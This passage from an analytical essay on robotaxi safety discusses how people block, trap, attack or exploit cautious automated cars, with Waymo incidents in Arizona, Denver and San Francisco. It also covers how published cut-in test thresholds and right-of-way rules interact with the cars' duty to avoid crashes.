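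Widespread exploitation has not appeared, but a slow increase would be easy to miss because there is no crash report when a pedestrian steps out and makes a robotaxi brake.

### Blocking and trapping robotaxis

Some people want to stop the car rather than get past it. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) calls this "griefing", a term from online gaming, and describes playful to aggressive examples from road studies with a hidden driver. When Waymo was testing in Chandler, Arizona, police recorded more than 20 attacks, according to Stern's *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle*. People threw rocks, punctured a tire, swerved toward the cars and in one case pointed a gun.

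A case in Denver shows how easily one person can immobilize a cautious car. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man stops a Waymo by pulling his Toyota in front of it, then surrounds it with traffic cones, which its software treats as a road closure. He also throws eggs. Police attribute about 30 incidents to him since Waymo began service there in September, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Waymo put its costs at roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office said in November that it didn't believe he had committed a crime, because there was no damage, though it was still collecting evidence.

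In a much more serious case in May 2026, two people attacked a stationary Waymo in San Francisco and shattered its windshield with a passenger in the front seat. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that for about 10 minutes the passenger could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car.

Robotaxis can get stuck even when no one is deliberately blocking them. On July 4, 2026, Waymos came to a standstill in San Francisco's holiday traffic and blocked key streets. In a letter to the state, the mayor described them as struggling with growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians. Harsher penalties for people who block cars would not have helped with that problem.

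### What a known limit invites

Other people can use a stated limit on what the car must survive to judge how far they can push it. Under the UN's cut-in test, an automated car that is 10 m/s faster than an intruding vehicle must avoid a collision if the gap is more than 11.8 meters. A driver who knows this can cut in at 13 meters and expect the automated car to brake at about 5.3 m/s². The same move in front of a human driver would be a gamble. The intruder gains a place in the queue, while the automated car's passengers get a jolt and the driver behind them has to react. If the intruder misjudges the gap by 2 meters and cuts in at 11, the test no longer requires the automated car to avoid a collision.

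Keeping the limits secret would not help much. The players in Cooper's experiment discovered within a few rounds, without being told, that the car would back off. Secrecy would also defeat the purpose of the Mobileye researchers' proposal to have regulators set common values.

Right of way conflicts with the duty to avoid a crash. Right-of-way rules require a pedestrian at a red light to wait, but the evasive rule in RSS requires the car to brake if the pedestrian steps out anyway and the car can brake safely. Both rules are sensible in any single encounter, but together they let whoever violates right of way go first every time. The car can't solve this by braking less, because it can't reliably distinguish someone who is testing it from a child who hasn't seen it.

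A cautious car can yield less readily before a conflict begins. According to the WSJ, Waymos used to let the other driver go first when both reached a stop sign together. A more assertive car can take its turn there without weakening its response to someone already in its path. If violations still occur, the penalty has to come afterward, through a horn or a fine, rather than from the car failing to stop.

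### Careless, opportunistic and malicious behavior

Distracted pedestrians and drivers who drift out of their lanes are not responding to the car's policy, so such carelessness should remain about as common as it was before automated cars arrived. Recordings of ordinary traffic are therefore a reasonable guide to it. A bounded adversary set can cover it up to whatever limit the designer chooses.

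People who exploit a cautious car want to save time without getting hurt. They rely on the car to react, so they have a strong reason to avoid moves it can't safely respond to. A car that plans for a bounded set of behaviors can therefore usually avoid a crash, but not the delay. Enlarging the set may increase delays, because a car that yields to smaller threats is easier to exploit. Recordings of human drivers will also understate how often people behave this way, since people take fewer chances with drivers who might not stop. If a designer sets a limit at the 99th percentile of such recordings, people may reach it in far more than one in a hundred encounters.

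Malicious behavior can fall inside or outside a typical adversary set. The man in Denver stayed inside it when he stopped in front of a car, and the car stopped safely, as he intended. A driver who is willing to crash can choose a maneuver outside the set, such as a sudden swerve from the next lane, and only a worst-case analysis covers such maneuvers.

The attack in San Francisco shows a different gap in most of the safety models. They define danger as a collision between moving road users, so they treat a stationary car as safe, or at least as having met its requirements. But staying still endangers a passenger who is under attack. A remote operator could perhaps drive the car away, but only if it could leave without endangering the people around it, and attackers can prevent that by standing close to the bumper.
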